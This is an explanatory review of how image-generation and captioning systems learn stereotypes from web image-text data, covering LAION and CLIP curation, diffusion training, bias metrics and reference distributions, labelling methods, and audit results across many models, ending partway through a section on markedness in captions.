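# Bias and stereotypes in AI systems that generate and describe images, and their roots in training data

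## How image systems learn from captioned pictures

Text-to-image systems, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image generator in ChatGPT, produce pictures from written prompts. Image-to-text systems label or describe pictures, for example for blind users or for people searching a photo library. Both kinds learn from image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and the text that accompanied it. Developers gather billions of these pairs, mostly from the web, and then discard most of them.

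The resulting systems often show or describe people, countries and sensitive subjects in skewed or stereotyped ways. Many researchers trace the skew to the image-caption pairs and to curation, the choices that turn raw web data into a training set. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

### From a web page to a training set

When a clinic's website shows a photograph of a doctor, the page's code contains an image tag that gives the address of the picture file. The tag may also include alt-text, a few words that stand in for the picture when it fails to load. Screen readers speak the alt-text aloud, and search engines use it to index the page.

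*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a photograph becomes a training example. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. A recent monthly snapshot covers around three billion pages. LAION's software searched the archive for image tags with an alt-text, ran a language detector over the text and stored the image addresses in a database. Roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures. The team discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, then scored how well each picture matched its text and removed the poor matches. That last step removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. The published dataset is a list of links with the text, the image dimensions, the match score and the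 outputs of detectors for watermarks and unsafe content. It does not include the pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download them again.

Alt-text is an uneven source of descriptions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1 percent of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9 percent of those with alt-text had something useless such as "blank". Site owners also write much of it to rank higher in search results. Even careful text may not describe what is visible. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) separates descriptions, which state what a picture shows, from captions, which add background such as the sitter's birthplace. Writers also leave out whatever they take for granted. The clinic's alt-text may well read "doctor at work"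 and omit the doctor's sex, skin colour and country, all of which the photograph shows.

### How CLIP matches images and texts

The match score in LAION's pipeline comes from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They used 400 million image-text pairs, which OpenAI has not released. To collect them, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list was built up from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

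CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. The score is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the image and caption vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION kept pairs with English captions that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26.

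Training runs on batches of N pairs. A batch allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, and only N of them are real. Each training step adjusts both encoders so that the similarity of the real pairs rises and that of the N² − N false ones falls. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, this means picking out 32,768 real pairs among roughly 1.07 billion combinations. The loss for image i is

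$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a learned number that controls how heavily close rivals count. A second term does the same for each text against all the images, and the total loss averages the two.

After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples. The user writes each candidate label as a phrase and picks the one that CLIP scores as most similar to the picture. Developers use the same method to filter pictures. For instance, the pipeline in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo with text overlay" and "a clean photograph without watermarks" to estimate the chance that it carries a watermark.

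A model can lower its loss by using any visible feature that helps to tell one text from another, even if that feature isn't part of what the words mean. If photographs captioned with the word "doctor" mostly show men, the model learns to treat a man's face as evidence for "doctor". Hong and colleagues cite an audit that found CLIP labelled pictures of men as "doctor" or "executive" more often than pictures of women. Such associations can spread to other datasets and systems, because LAION selected its image-text pairs by CLIP score and many image generators use CLIP to encode their prompts.

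### From noise to image, and from image to text

Most of the image generators in the research on bias are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, set out the method for Google's Imagen. A training step takes a picture x with its text and mixes in random noise ε:

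$$z_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step number t sets how much of the mixture is noise, from almost none to almost all. The network receives the noisy picture and the encoded text and predicts the clean picture. Training adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise. The network uses the user's encoded prompt to predict a clean picture, the sampler moves the noisy image part of the way towards that prediction, and these two steps repeat until the image is clean. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

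The text enters through cross-attention, a type of layer that lets each part of the image draw on the encoded words. Its influence also depends on a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, Saharia and colleagues blanked out the text in 10 percent of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a text c and without one. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

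$$\tilde{\epsilon}=w\,\epsilon(z_t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

At w = 1 the second term vanishes and the guidance is off. A larger w pushes the picture further towards the features that distinguish images with that text from images in general. The picture then matches the prompt better, but at high settings the colours become saturated and the pictures look unnatural.

Later systems vary the details. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, moved the denoising into a compressed version of the image, which reduced the computation needed for training. The recent model in *WaiT for the Signal* still uses a fixed text encoder, cross-attention and guidance, with the same 10 percent rate of blank text. Diffusion is no longer universal. The generator in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) predicts a series of discrete visual codes,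 which a decoder turns into pixels, but it also learns from image-text pairs.

Imagen's text encoder, T5-XXL, learned from text without pictures. Saharia and colleagues acknowledge that Imagen therefore inherits the social biases of large language models. These biases complicate any account that blames image data alone, because filtering image-text pairs cannot remove them.

A captioning model reverses the task. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses them to predict the text, one word or word fragment at a time. Radford and colleagues tried this objective first when developing CLIP, but dropped it because the exact words people put next to a picture vary so much that the model learned slowly. Captioning has since become routine at much larger scale. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) reports more than a billion training images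 for a model that accepts pictures and writes text, with captions and alt-text among its crawled material. Developers now also use captioning models to rewrite the text in the training pairs for image generators, so a captioner's habits of description can become part of what a generator learns.

### What a short prompt leaves open

A picture has to show details that a sentence can leave out. The prompt "a doctor at work" gives only an occupation and an activity, but a realistic image of it also needs a person with an apparent sex, age and skin colour, as well as clothes, a room and equipment that place the scene in a rich or poor clinic somewhere in the world. Such prompts are underspecified, so the model has to supply the missing details.

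Hutchinson and colleagues argue that when a description leaves out a detail, a model is likely to revert to correlations in its training data. English makes this problem worse for gender because its grammar does not require speakers to specify it. Their example, "a boss addressing workers", might well produce a boss who looks male. Place raises a similar problem because weddings, breakfasts and banknotes look different around the world. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" even has to put the steering wheel on the left or right.

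Image systems can learn stereotypes because they are trained to reproduce patterns in their data. Suppose that 70 of every 100 training pictures captioned with the word "doctor" show a man. A model that reproduced its data exactly would draw a man in about 70 of every 100 pictures of doctors, even though no user had asked for a man and few captions had mentioned the doctor's gender. Early evidence loosely fits this account. In a small internal assessment of Imagen, Saharia and colleagues found an overall tendency towards lighter skin tones and a tendency for pictures of professions to follow Western gender stereotypes. They called the assessment preliminary and did not compare the pictures with the training data.

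A model has no neutral default image of a doctor. Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. A system can keep the prompt's ambiguity, for example by showing a stick figure or a person seen from behind, or it can return a set of images that covers the range of interpretations. They consider the second more practical, but someone must still decide which possibilities to include.

### Harm to a group's image and harm to its opportunities

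Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish between allocative harm (they write "allocational") and representational harm, following Barocas and colleagues (2017). Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing. Representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. Their example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. On this account, the search results harm women as a group, even though no particular woman loses a job when they appear.

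The harms from image systems are mostly representational, since few organisations use these systems to allocate jobs or loans. However, *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in text-to-image models, describes how misrepresentation can lead to further harms, including lost economic opportunities. It also lists quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some groups.

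*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses five kinds of representational harm, which can be illustrated with a photograph of a woman doctor in a headscarf. A caption that calls her a nurse stereotypes her. One that fails to recognise the headscarf erases something associated with her group, and a contemptuous one is demeaning. A caption that assigns her a religion denies her the chance to identify herself, and it may also reify the group by treating a link between appearance and identity as a fact of nature. Katzman and colleagues show that attempts to reduce one kind of harm may conflict with attempts to reduce another.

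### The stages of curation

Developers arrange the work differently, but published pipelines share most of the following stages, in roughly this order.

1. Sourcing: the developer chooses web crawls, existing datasets, licensed collections or a mixture.
2. Extraction: software pulls out images with their alt-text or other captions and often sorts them by language.
3. Format checks: simple rules drop broken files, tiny images and very short texts.
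4. Safety filtering: classifiers remove or flag pornographic, violent or illegal material.
5. Deduplication: software finds identical and near-identical images and removes the copies.
6. Matching: a model such as CLIP scores each pair, and pairs below a threshold go.
7. Quality and aesthetic filtering: further models score sharpness, watermarks and visual appeal.
8. Recaptioning: a vision-language model, which takes images as input and writes text about them, replaces or supplements the web captions.
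9. Synthetic data: the developer adds machine-made pairs for subjects or skills that the remaining data cover poorly.
10. Staging: training begins on the broad set and ends on a smaller one that has passed stricter thresholds.

Data pipelines can discard most of the image-text pairs they start with. The pipeline in *MONET* (2026), an open dataset that draws on LAION and other collections, kept 103.8 million of 2.9 billion raw pairs, or under 4 percent. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports a cut from about 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion, with thresholds that tighten as training proceeds, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven successive filtering stages. Recaptioning can also replace the original web text entirely. For *LLaDA-Image* (2026), vision-language models wrote the captions from the image content alone, whereas *Imagen 3* (2024) describes training on both original and synthetic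 captions for each image. Each stage can make a group or place rarer in the data or change how it is described.

### Which developers disclose their data

Outsiders can examine these effects only where they can see the data. Early Stable Diffusion is the important case because its developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, which anyone could download and search. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of possible biases. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

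Most current commercial developers describe their training data in general terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers, but names no dataset. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than a billion images and identifies the main web domains only as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) gives more detail. It reports over a billion images, training text in English, web alt-text alongside extensive recaptioning, and a crawl skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and hosts. Developers can also train on licensed collections. Getty Images' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* lists 479 million fully licensed images.

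Some of these documents exist because European Union law requires them. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades the results. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and lists 46 models for which the group found none, among them Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast and several versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2. On a scale from A+ to F, its grades for image generators run from A+ down to D:

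| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Even a training-data summary that earns a good grade may be of little help to someone studying stereotypes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should increase transparency and help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights. That purpose requires information about where images came from much more than about who appears in them. Microsoft's summary, for example, lists country domains such as .jp, .de and .br but gives no count of the people or places in the pictures.

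Some research projects name their sources. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* lists the public datasets behind its 326 million image-text pairs from the web, and MONET's builders used only open collections. A researcher can count the men and women in such a dataset's pictures captioned with the word "doctor", then compare them with pictures the model generates from the same word. With a closed model, the researcher can examine only the generated pictures. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Situating the social issues of image generation models* that researchers often have to identify problems in training data by analysing output. Output can show that a model draws mostly male doctors, but the cause might be the web data, a filter, the recaptioning, the text encoder or the training method.

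## What counts as bias in a set of images

Whether a set of generated pictures of doctors is biased depends on how many men the pictures should show and how reliably people can identify the men in them. Researchers settle both points in different ways and do not always say how. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that papers sometimes confuse bias, a measured disparity, with fairness, a standard the pictures should meet.

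### Under-representation, stereotype and default

A set of images under-represents a group when the group's share of the images is below its share in a reference distribution, the proportions the researcher has chosen for comparison. If group g's share is q_g in the reference and p_g in the images, the shortfall is q_g − p_g. This measures only how often the group appears, not how the people look or what they are doing.

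A stereotype is a simplified, widely held association between a group and a trait, role or setting. Finding one in images therefore takes evidence about what people believe as well as a count. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, put this into a formula. For a concept C, such as doctors, and an attribute A that people commonly associate with it, such as being male, their stereotype score is

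$$\Psi=\max\bigl(0,\;P(A\mid D,C)-P^{*}(A\mid C)\bigr)$$

where P(A | D, C) is the attribute's share in the generated images D and P*(A | C) is its share in the real world. The images contain the stereotype if the score reaches a margin set in advance. The score works in one direction only, so a model that draws too few male doctors scores zero.

Someone also has to supply the list of associations. Dehdashtian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for candidates. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of stereotyped sentences written by people, which mostly reflect beliefs in the United States. Twelve volunteers checked a sample of 100 and recognised a real stereotype in 75.9 percent of their judgements.

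A default is the kind of person or place a model shows when the prompt doesn't specify one. Dai and colleagues use a narrower measure, the default rate, which is the share of images from a neutral prompt that show the stereotypical attribute. This rate alone would miss a default that goes against the stereotype, so they also report how often the opposite attribute appears.

Each of these can occur without the others. If a model responds to "a person" with faces of every age and dozens of ethnicities but never draws an Indigenous Australian, it under-represents that group, yet it has no single default and attaches no trait to anyone. A stereotype can appear even when the prompt is specific. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for "a disabled woman leading a meeting"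 and got a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else instead of leading the meeting. A model that draws a man every time for "a Catholic priest" has a male default that matches the actual priesthood.

Mixed cases are common. Dehdashtian and colleagues give the example of a model that draws mostly female doctors. It defaults to women and under-represents men, but it doesn't reproduce the familiar stereotype that doctors are male. Similarly, when they asked Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 for "an Indian person", 31.6 percent of the pictures showed men, compared with 51 percent of the population. Because men were under-represented, the stereotype score for "man" was zero.

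### One hundred nurses and three verdicts

The choice of reference can reverse a judgment about whether a set of images overrepresents a group. In a hypothetical example, a model receives the prompt "a photo of a nurse" 100 times, and 95 of the pictures show women. That is more than the 85 percent of nurses who are women in the labour statistics of the user's country, but slightly less than the 96 percent of training pictures captioned with the word "nurse" that show women.

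| Reference distribution | Women expected | Women drawn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 95 | The pictures severely under-represent men |
| Labour statistics | 85 | 95 | The pictures exaggerate a real imbalance |
| Training data | 96 | 95 | The model reproduces its data |

With only 100 pictures, chance could move the share of women by several percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 percent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the share differs from an equal split or from the labour statistics, but it could easily explain the one-point difference from the training data.

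The stereotype score subtracts the real-world share of women among nurses from their share in the images, giving 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. That counts as a stereotype if the margin is 0.05 but not if it is 0.15. The same gap looks larger when measured for men, who make up 5% of nurses in the images and 15% in reality, so they appear at only a third of their real rate.

### Choosing the reference distribution

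A standard of equal shares needs no outside data and no choice of country. It also suits the view that a picture of a nurse should suggest who could hold the job as much as who holds it now. But almost every set of images fails it. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with each of four models, and more than 110 of the 120 sets differed significantly from an even split. With 50 images, a split of 33 to 17 is already significant, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how large the skews were. The target share also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. With seven racial groups, each should get about 14 percent of the pictures, but merging two of them raises the target to 17 percent. For some attributes the standard is absurd. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that it would require half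 of all pictured Iranians to wear turbans, when about 0.2 percent of Iranians do.

Comparing images with real-world statistics avoids that absurdity and distinguishes a model that exaggerates an imbalance from one that reflects it. But it also treats the present state of the world as the target, so a model that drew exactly as few female pilots as airlines employ would pass. Most audits use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which have little relevance to a user in Lagos or Jakarta. The Bureau counts two genders and records how workers identify themselves, whereas an audit of images can only record how invented people look. For many prompts, such as "an attractive person", no official statistics exist.

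Even careful researchers can use doubtful baselines. Dehdashtian and colleagues put the real-world share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero at 50 percent, and use the same figure for hats and embroidered clothing. These figures look like placeholders, and if they are too high, the stereotype scores calculated from them are too low.

The training data are the right reference for the narrower question of whether a model adds skew (bias amplification) or only reproduces the skew in its data. If the generated images match the training data, the model has not amplified the bias, but the images are still as skewed as the data. This comparison is impossible for closed datasets and difficult for open ones. *GLEaN* (2026) looked at samples for "nurse" from LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, and found dolls and sexualised costumes among them. A researcher has to decide whether those count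 as nurses. Captions also differ from the short prompts that people type. For this reason, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studied pictures of lawyers, used no training-data baseline for LAION-5B and tracked only how the skew changed with the generation settings.

Whatever reference researchers choose, they still need a rule for how much deviation from it is too much. Smith and colleagues found that most studies name a target and measure the distance to it without setting such a rule. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) is an exception. By Smith and colleagues' account, only 8 of the 43 occupations tested in that paper fell within 5 percent of the US workforce figures.

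Correct proportions can also hide a lack of variety. A model could match an even split by repeating the same two pictures of doctors, one of a man and one of a woman. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore add a second score, which measures how closely the main directions of variation in a set of images align with an attribute. In their tests, Stable Diffusion 3 improved on some stereotype scores but tended to produce less varied pictures.

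### Labelling faces and skin tones

The most common way to count people is to run a classifier over the images. The program finds a face, compares it with patterns learned from labelled photographs and returns a category such as "woman" or "white". Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used such a program for perceived gender, race and age, and built a separate procedure for skin tone:

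1. Software evens out the contrast and corrects the colour cast, taking the brightest background pixels as its estimate of white.
2. A detector finds the largest face and aligns it.
3. A map of 468 facial landmarks marks out the skin and excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the remaining pixels into four colours, and the program averages the most common ones.
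5. The program matches this average to the nearest tone on three published scales, including the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

The procedure measures pixel colour, which is not quite the same as complexion. Balestri notes that lighting alone can shift a reading by more than one step on the Monk scale. The models also tended to give women blush and warm make-up, which makes their skin register as darker. The race classifier labelled about 96 percent of the faces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image white, but the skin measurements for the same pictures extended well into medium tones. Either the model drew many tanned white people or the classifier overused its largest category.

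Classifiers also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that Balestri cites, commercial gender classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women more than 30 percent of the time. Nearly all gender classifiers label everyone as either a man or a woman, so no one can be counted as non-binary.

Human labellers avoid some of these errors. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) had nine people of varied backgrounds label each image independently and took the majority view. But the labellers could choose from only two genders and seven racial groups. The study also dropped images on which the labellers reached no consensus, which removes the most ambiguous-looking people and may make a model's output look more sharply divided than it is.

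A cheaper way to categorize generated images is to use CLIP. Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to convert photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race into vectors, then averaged the vectors for each category. They assigned each generated face to the category whose average was closest to the face's own vector. Dehdashtian and colleagues used CLIP to pick which of two phrases, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", better matched each image.

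Using CLIP to label generated images is a problem because it shares components and training data with some of the generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Bianchi and colleagues tested, uses CLIP to process its prompts. The version of CLIP in Dehdashtian and colleagues' study was trained on LAION-2B, which also supplied training data for early Stable Diffusion. If CLIP and the generator have both learned to associate white coats with men, CLIP may label a woman in a white coat as male. Bianchi and colleagues partly avoid this objection by presenting their labels as the model's own representation of the image. Dehdashtian and colleagues use theirs as a plain count, and some of the numbers look wrong. In their results for FLUX.1 and "a Mexican person", 50.1 percent of the pictures show men but 84.7 percent show a moustache, which would mean that at least a third show someone with a moustache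 who isn't a man.

### Clustering without fixed identity labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid identity labels in *Stable Bias*, reasoning that an invented person has no gender or ethnicity to discover. They generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts, which combined 17 ethnicity phrases with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person". BLIP, a vision-language model, turned each portrait into a vector, and the team clustered the vectors into 24 regions of similar-looking people. They then generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which region each picture fell into.

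The researchers describe each region by the prompts that produced its portraits, so nobody has to decide whether a given face is, for example, Latina. The largest region held 40.1 percent of all the profession pictures. Its portraits came mostly from prompts with "man" or no gender, and "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity. Because the prompts vary gender and ethnicity together, a region can also represent a combination, such as Black women.

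The method has limitations. It uses 24 regions for 68 combinations, so most regions mix several groups. BLIP has its own biases and was trained partly on LAION data. The method also still needs labels at the last step, because someone must decide which regions count as "woman" to compare the results with labour statistics.

### Association tests

Association tests skip the head count and measure resemblance. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, wrote prompts in sets of three that differed in a single word, for instance "person", "woman" and "man". They generated all three pictures from the same starting noise and converted each into a vector. If s is the average cosine similarity between two sets of pictures, the test is whether

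$$s(\text{neutral},\text{masculine})>s(\text{neutral},\text{feminine})$$

The neutral pictures were more similar to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones in all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested, on every measure of similarity. With version 1.4 and CLIP vectors, the neutral pictures scored 0.808 against the masculine ones and 0.794 against the feminine ones. *SCALEX* (2025) applies the same idea inside a diffusion model, checking whether the model's internal representation of "a doctor" is closer to male or female.

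These tests can detect things that a face classifier ignores, such as clothes, objects and the layout of a room. Wu and colleagues found that objects the prompt didn't mention appeared at different rates for men and women. But a gap of 0.014 shows only the direction of a difference, and readers can't convert it into a number of missing women.

### Asking a model what it sees

In visual question answering, a researcher gives a vision-language model an image and a question and tallies the answers. Luccioni and colleagues asked BLIP, "What word best describes this person's appearance?" They also had a captioning model describe each picture. Of the captions, 97.66 percent contained a gendered word and none contained "non-binary", while only 45.56 percent of BLIP's answers were gendered. The published shares of men and women exclude answers without a gendered word.

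Dai and colleagues used a stricter format, in which the judge chose between two attributes, shown in random order, or answered "neither". The results still depended on the judge. Among pictures that Alibaba's Qwen-Image made from neutral prompts, Alibaba's own Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it in 37.0 percent. The two judges almost never named opposite attributes. They differed because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" far more often.

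Some attributes do not show in a picture. For sexual orientation, nationality, disability and social class, Dai and colleagues' judges usually answered "neither", and they rarely recognised the attribute even when the prompt asked for it. A low stereotype count for these attributes therefore does not mean that a model avoids the stereotype.

Asking a fixed question about each image also reveals only what the question covers. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, instead used a detection model to list everything it could find in each picture. They repeated two earlier audits of professions this way. One repeat found 28.4 percent women, close to the 31.1 percent in *Stable Bias*. The other found 19.6 percent, where the original audit had found 31.6. A change of method can therefore move an audit's main result by 12 percentage points, which is more than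 many of the differences that audits report between models.

### The audits of 2022 and 2023

Bianchi and colleagues ran one of the best-known early audits on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person" or "a thug", or one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. For the descriptions, the images showed attractive people with pale skin and often blue eyes, thugs with dark skin, and terrorists with brown faces and beards. This part of the study is qualitative, and there are no statistics to check it against.

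The researchers compared CLIP's labels for the pictured occupations with US labour figures. CLIP labelled every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. It labelled 99 percent of software developers as white, compared with 56 percent of software developers in the American workforce. The researchers also found that the image model defaulted to North American settings. When they asked for a kitchen without naming a location, 96 percent of the pictures were closer to the model's North American kitchens than to its Asian or African ones. The figure for front doors was 99 percent.

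Luccioni and colleagues covered far more occupations and three systems. They sorted the professions into fifths by the share of women in the US workforce and measured how many pictures fell into the regions that they associated with the word "woman". All figures are percentages:

| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
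| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Women are under-represented almost everywhere in these results, including the bottom row, which points to a general tilt towards men. If the systems only exaggerated each job's stereotype, as the results from Bianchi and colleagues might suggest, women would be over-represented in that row. Bianchi and colleagues chose several of their occupations because of known imbalances, so their all-female nurses may be extreme cases.

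The two studies also disagree about DALL·E 2. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and both genders in its pictures of occupations and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues found it the least diverse of the three systems. Luccioni's team used it through its API and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, so the two teams may not have tested the same system.

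### Audits of newer models

The occupational skew has persisted in open models. Sufian and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures of ten professions with five popular models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. All or nearly all of the nurses and caregivers were women. Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 produced only male chief executives, and 3 percent of FLUX.1's chief executives were women.

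Newer versions of an image model are not reliably less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 images. Men appeared in 76.4 percent of the images, and SDXL was more skewed than the older version 1.5. Even in historically female occupations, 57.6 percent of the images showed men. This is hard to reconcile with Sufian and colleagues' result for nurses, and it suggests that results for "female jobs" depend heavily on which jobs a study includes.

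Dehdashtian and colleagues found lower stereotype scores in newer models overall, with large exceptions. They generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each model. Turbans appeared on 27.3 percent of the Iranians generated by Stable Diffusion 2 and 69 percent of those generated by Stable Diffusion 3. For the prompt "doctor", the share of men fell from 93 percent in version 2 to 78 percent in version 3, but for "Iranian doctor" it was 100 percent in version 3. They suggest that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 balanced the data for doctors after public criticism. That is a guess, but it would explain why the improvement disappeared when the prompt named a nationality.

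The spread between models has changed most. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the overall share of men ranged from 46.7 to 73.3 percent, depending on the model. Across all 13, men accounted for 93.0 percent of the pictures of male-stereotyped professions, 22.5 percent for female-stereotyped professions and 68.3 percent for professions with no gender stereotype. The last figure again suggests a general male default, separate from the stereotypes about particular jobs. But the best model came close to parity and also weakened the occupational stereotypes, so learning from web pictures does not inevitably produce a strong skew.

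Image models also no longer all share the same defaults. Balestri gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image four phrases for an unspecified human, 400 times each. A classifier labelled the people as women in 93.7 percent of Gemini's pictures and 29.4 percent of GPT's. GPT's results varied greatly between phrases that most people would treat as equivalent. It drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" and 27.5 percent for "someone". Both models drew people whom the classifier labelled white about 96 percent of the time. In Sufian and colleagues' study, by contrast, at least 95 percent of the people Qwen-Image drew looked East Asian in every profession except politician, where 98 percent looked white.

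Dai and colleagues extended their test beyond occupations to 1,831 scenes that evoke a recorded stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotyped, images from neutral prompts averaged 3.2 for Stable Diffusion 3, 3.4 for Qwen-Image and 3.5 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which followed its prompts almost perfectly. Google's Nano Banana 2 also averaged 3.2, but it returned no image for a fifth of the requests. These averages overstate how stereotyped images would be in ordinary use, because the team kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image had already leaned towards the stereotype. Before that selection, Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in about one scene in three.

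Users can try to override a default by naming what they want, but this does not always work. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2022 that most of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin. Dai and colleagues measured how often such requests succeed in Qwen-Image. When all three pictures from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 percent of requests for the stereotype and 54 percent of requests for the opposite. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled picture.

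## Who appears in the training data, and with what

Captioned pictures can reflect a social norm even if no caption states it. Photographers decide whom to photograph and where, and website owners decide which pictures to publish and what to write beside them. If the resulting pictures tend to show women in kitchens and men on sports fields, a model trained on them will associate women with kitchens.

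Early audits found such patterns in collections far smaller than LAION's. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), 47.4 percent of the pictures of people in COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written captions, show men and 21.0 percent show women. *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool that also measures how people appear, reports that men in COCO filled 27 percent of the picture on average and women 14 percent, and that people with darker skin tended to be smaller and further from the centre. Women appeared more often indoors, near furniture and appliances, while men appeared more often outdoors, near vehicles and sports equipment. In another collection, OpenImages, women and men appeared with pipe organs about equally often, but the men tended to be playing the organ and the women were often just standing near it.

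### Markedness in captions

Linguists call a word marked when speakers add something to its plain, unmarked form, such as the "-s" in English plurals. *Marked Personas* (2023) explains how scholars extended the idea to social groups. American writers usually mention people's race only when they aren't white, and masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender. A caption writer may therefore put "female mechanic" under a photograph of a woman and just "mechanic" under a photograph of a man.

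*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that people describing images in Dutch, German and English often used words such as "black" or "Asian" for people who were not white. In Dutch and German, they called someone white only to contrast that person with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. Paid describers risked rejection if they wrote something too general, which may have encouraged them to mention ethnicity.

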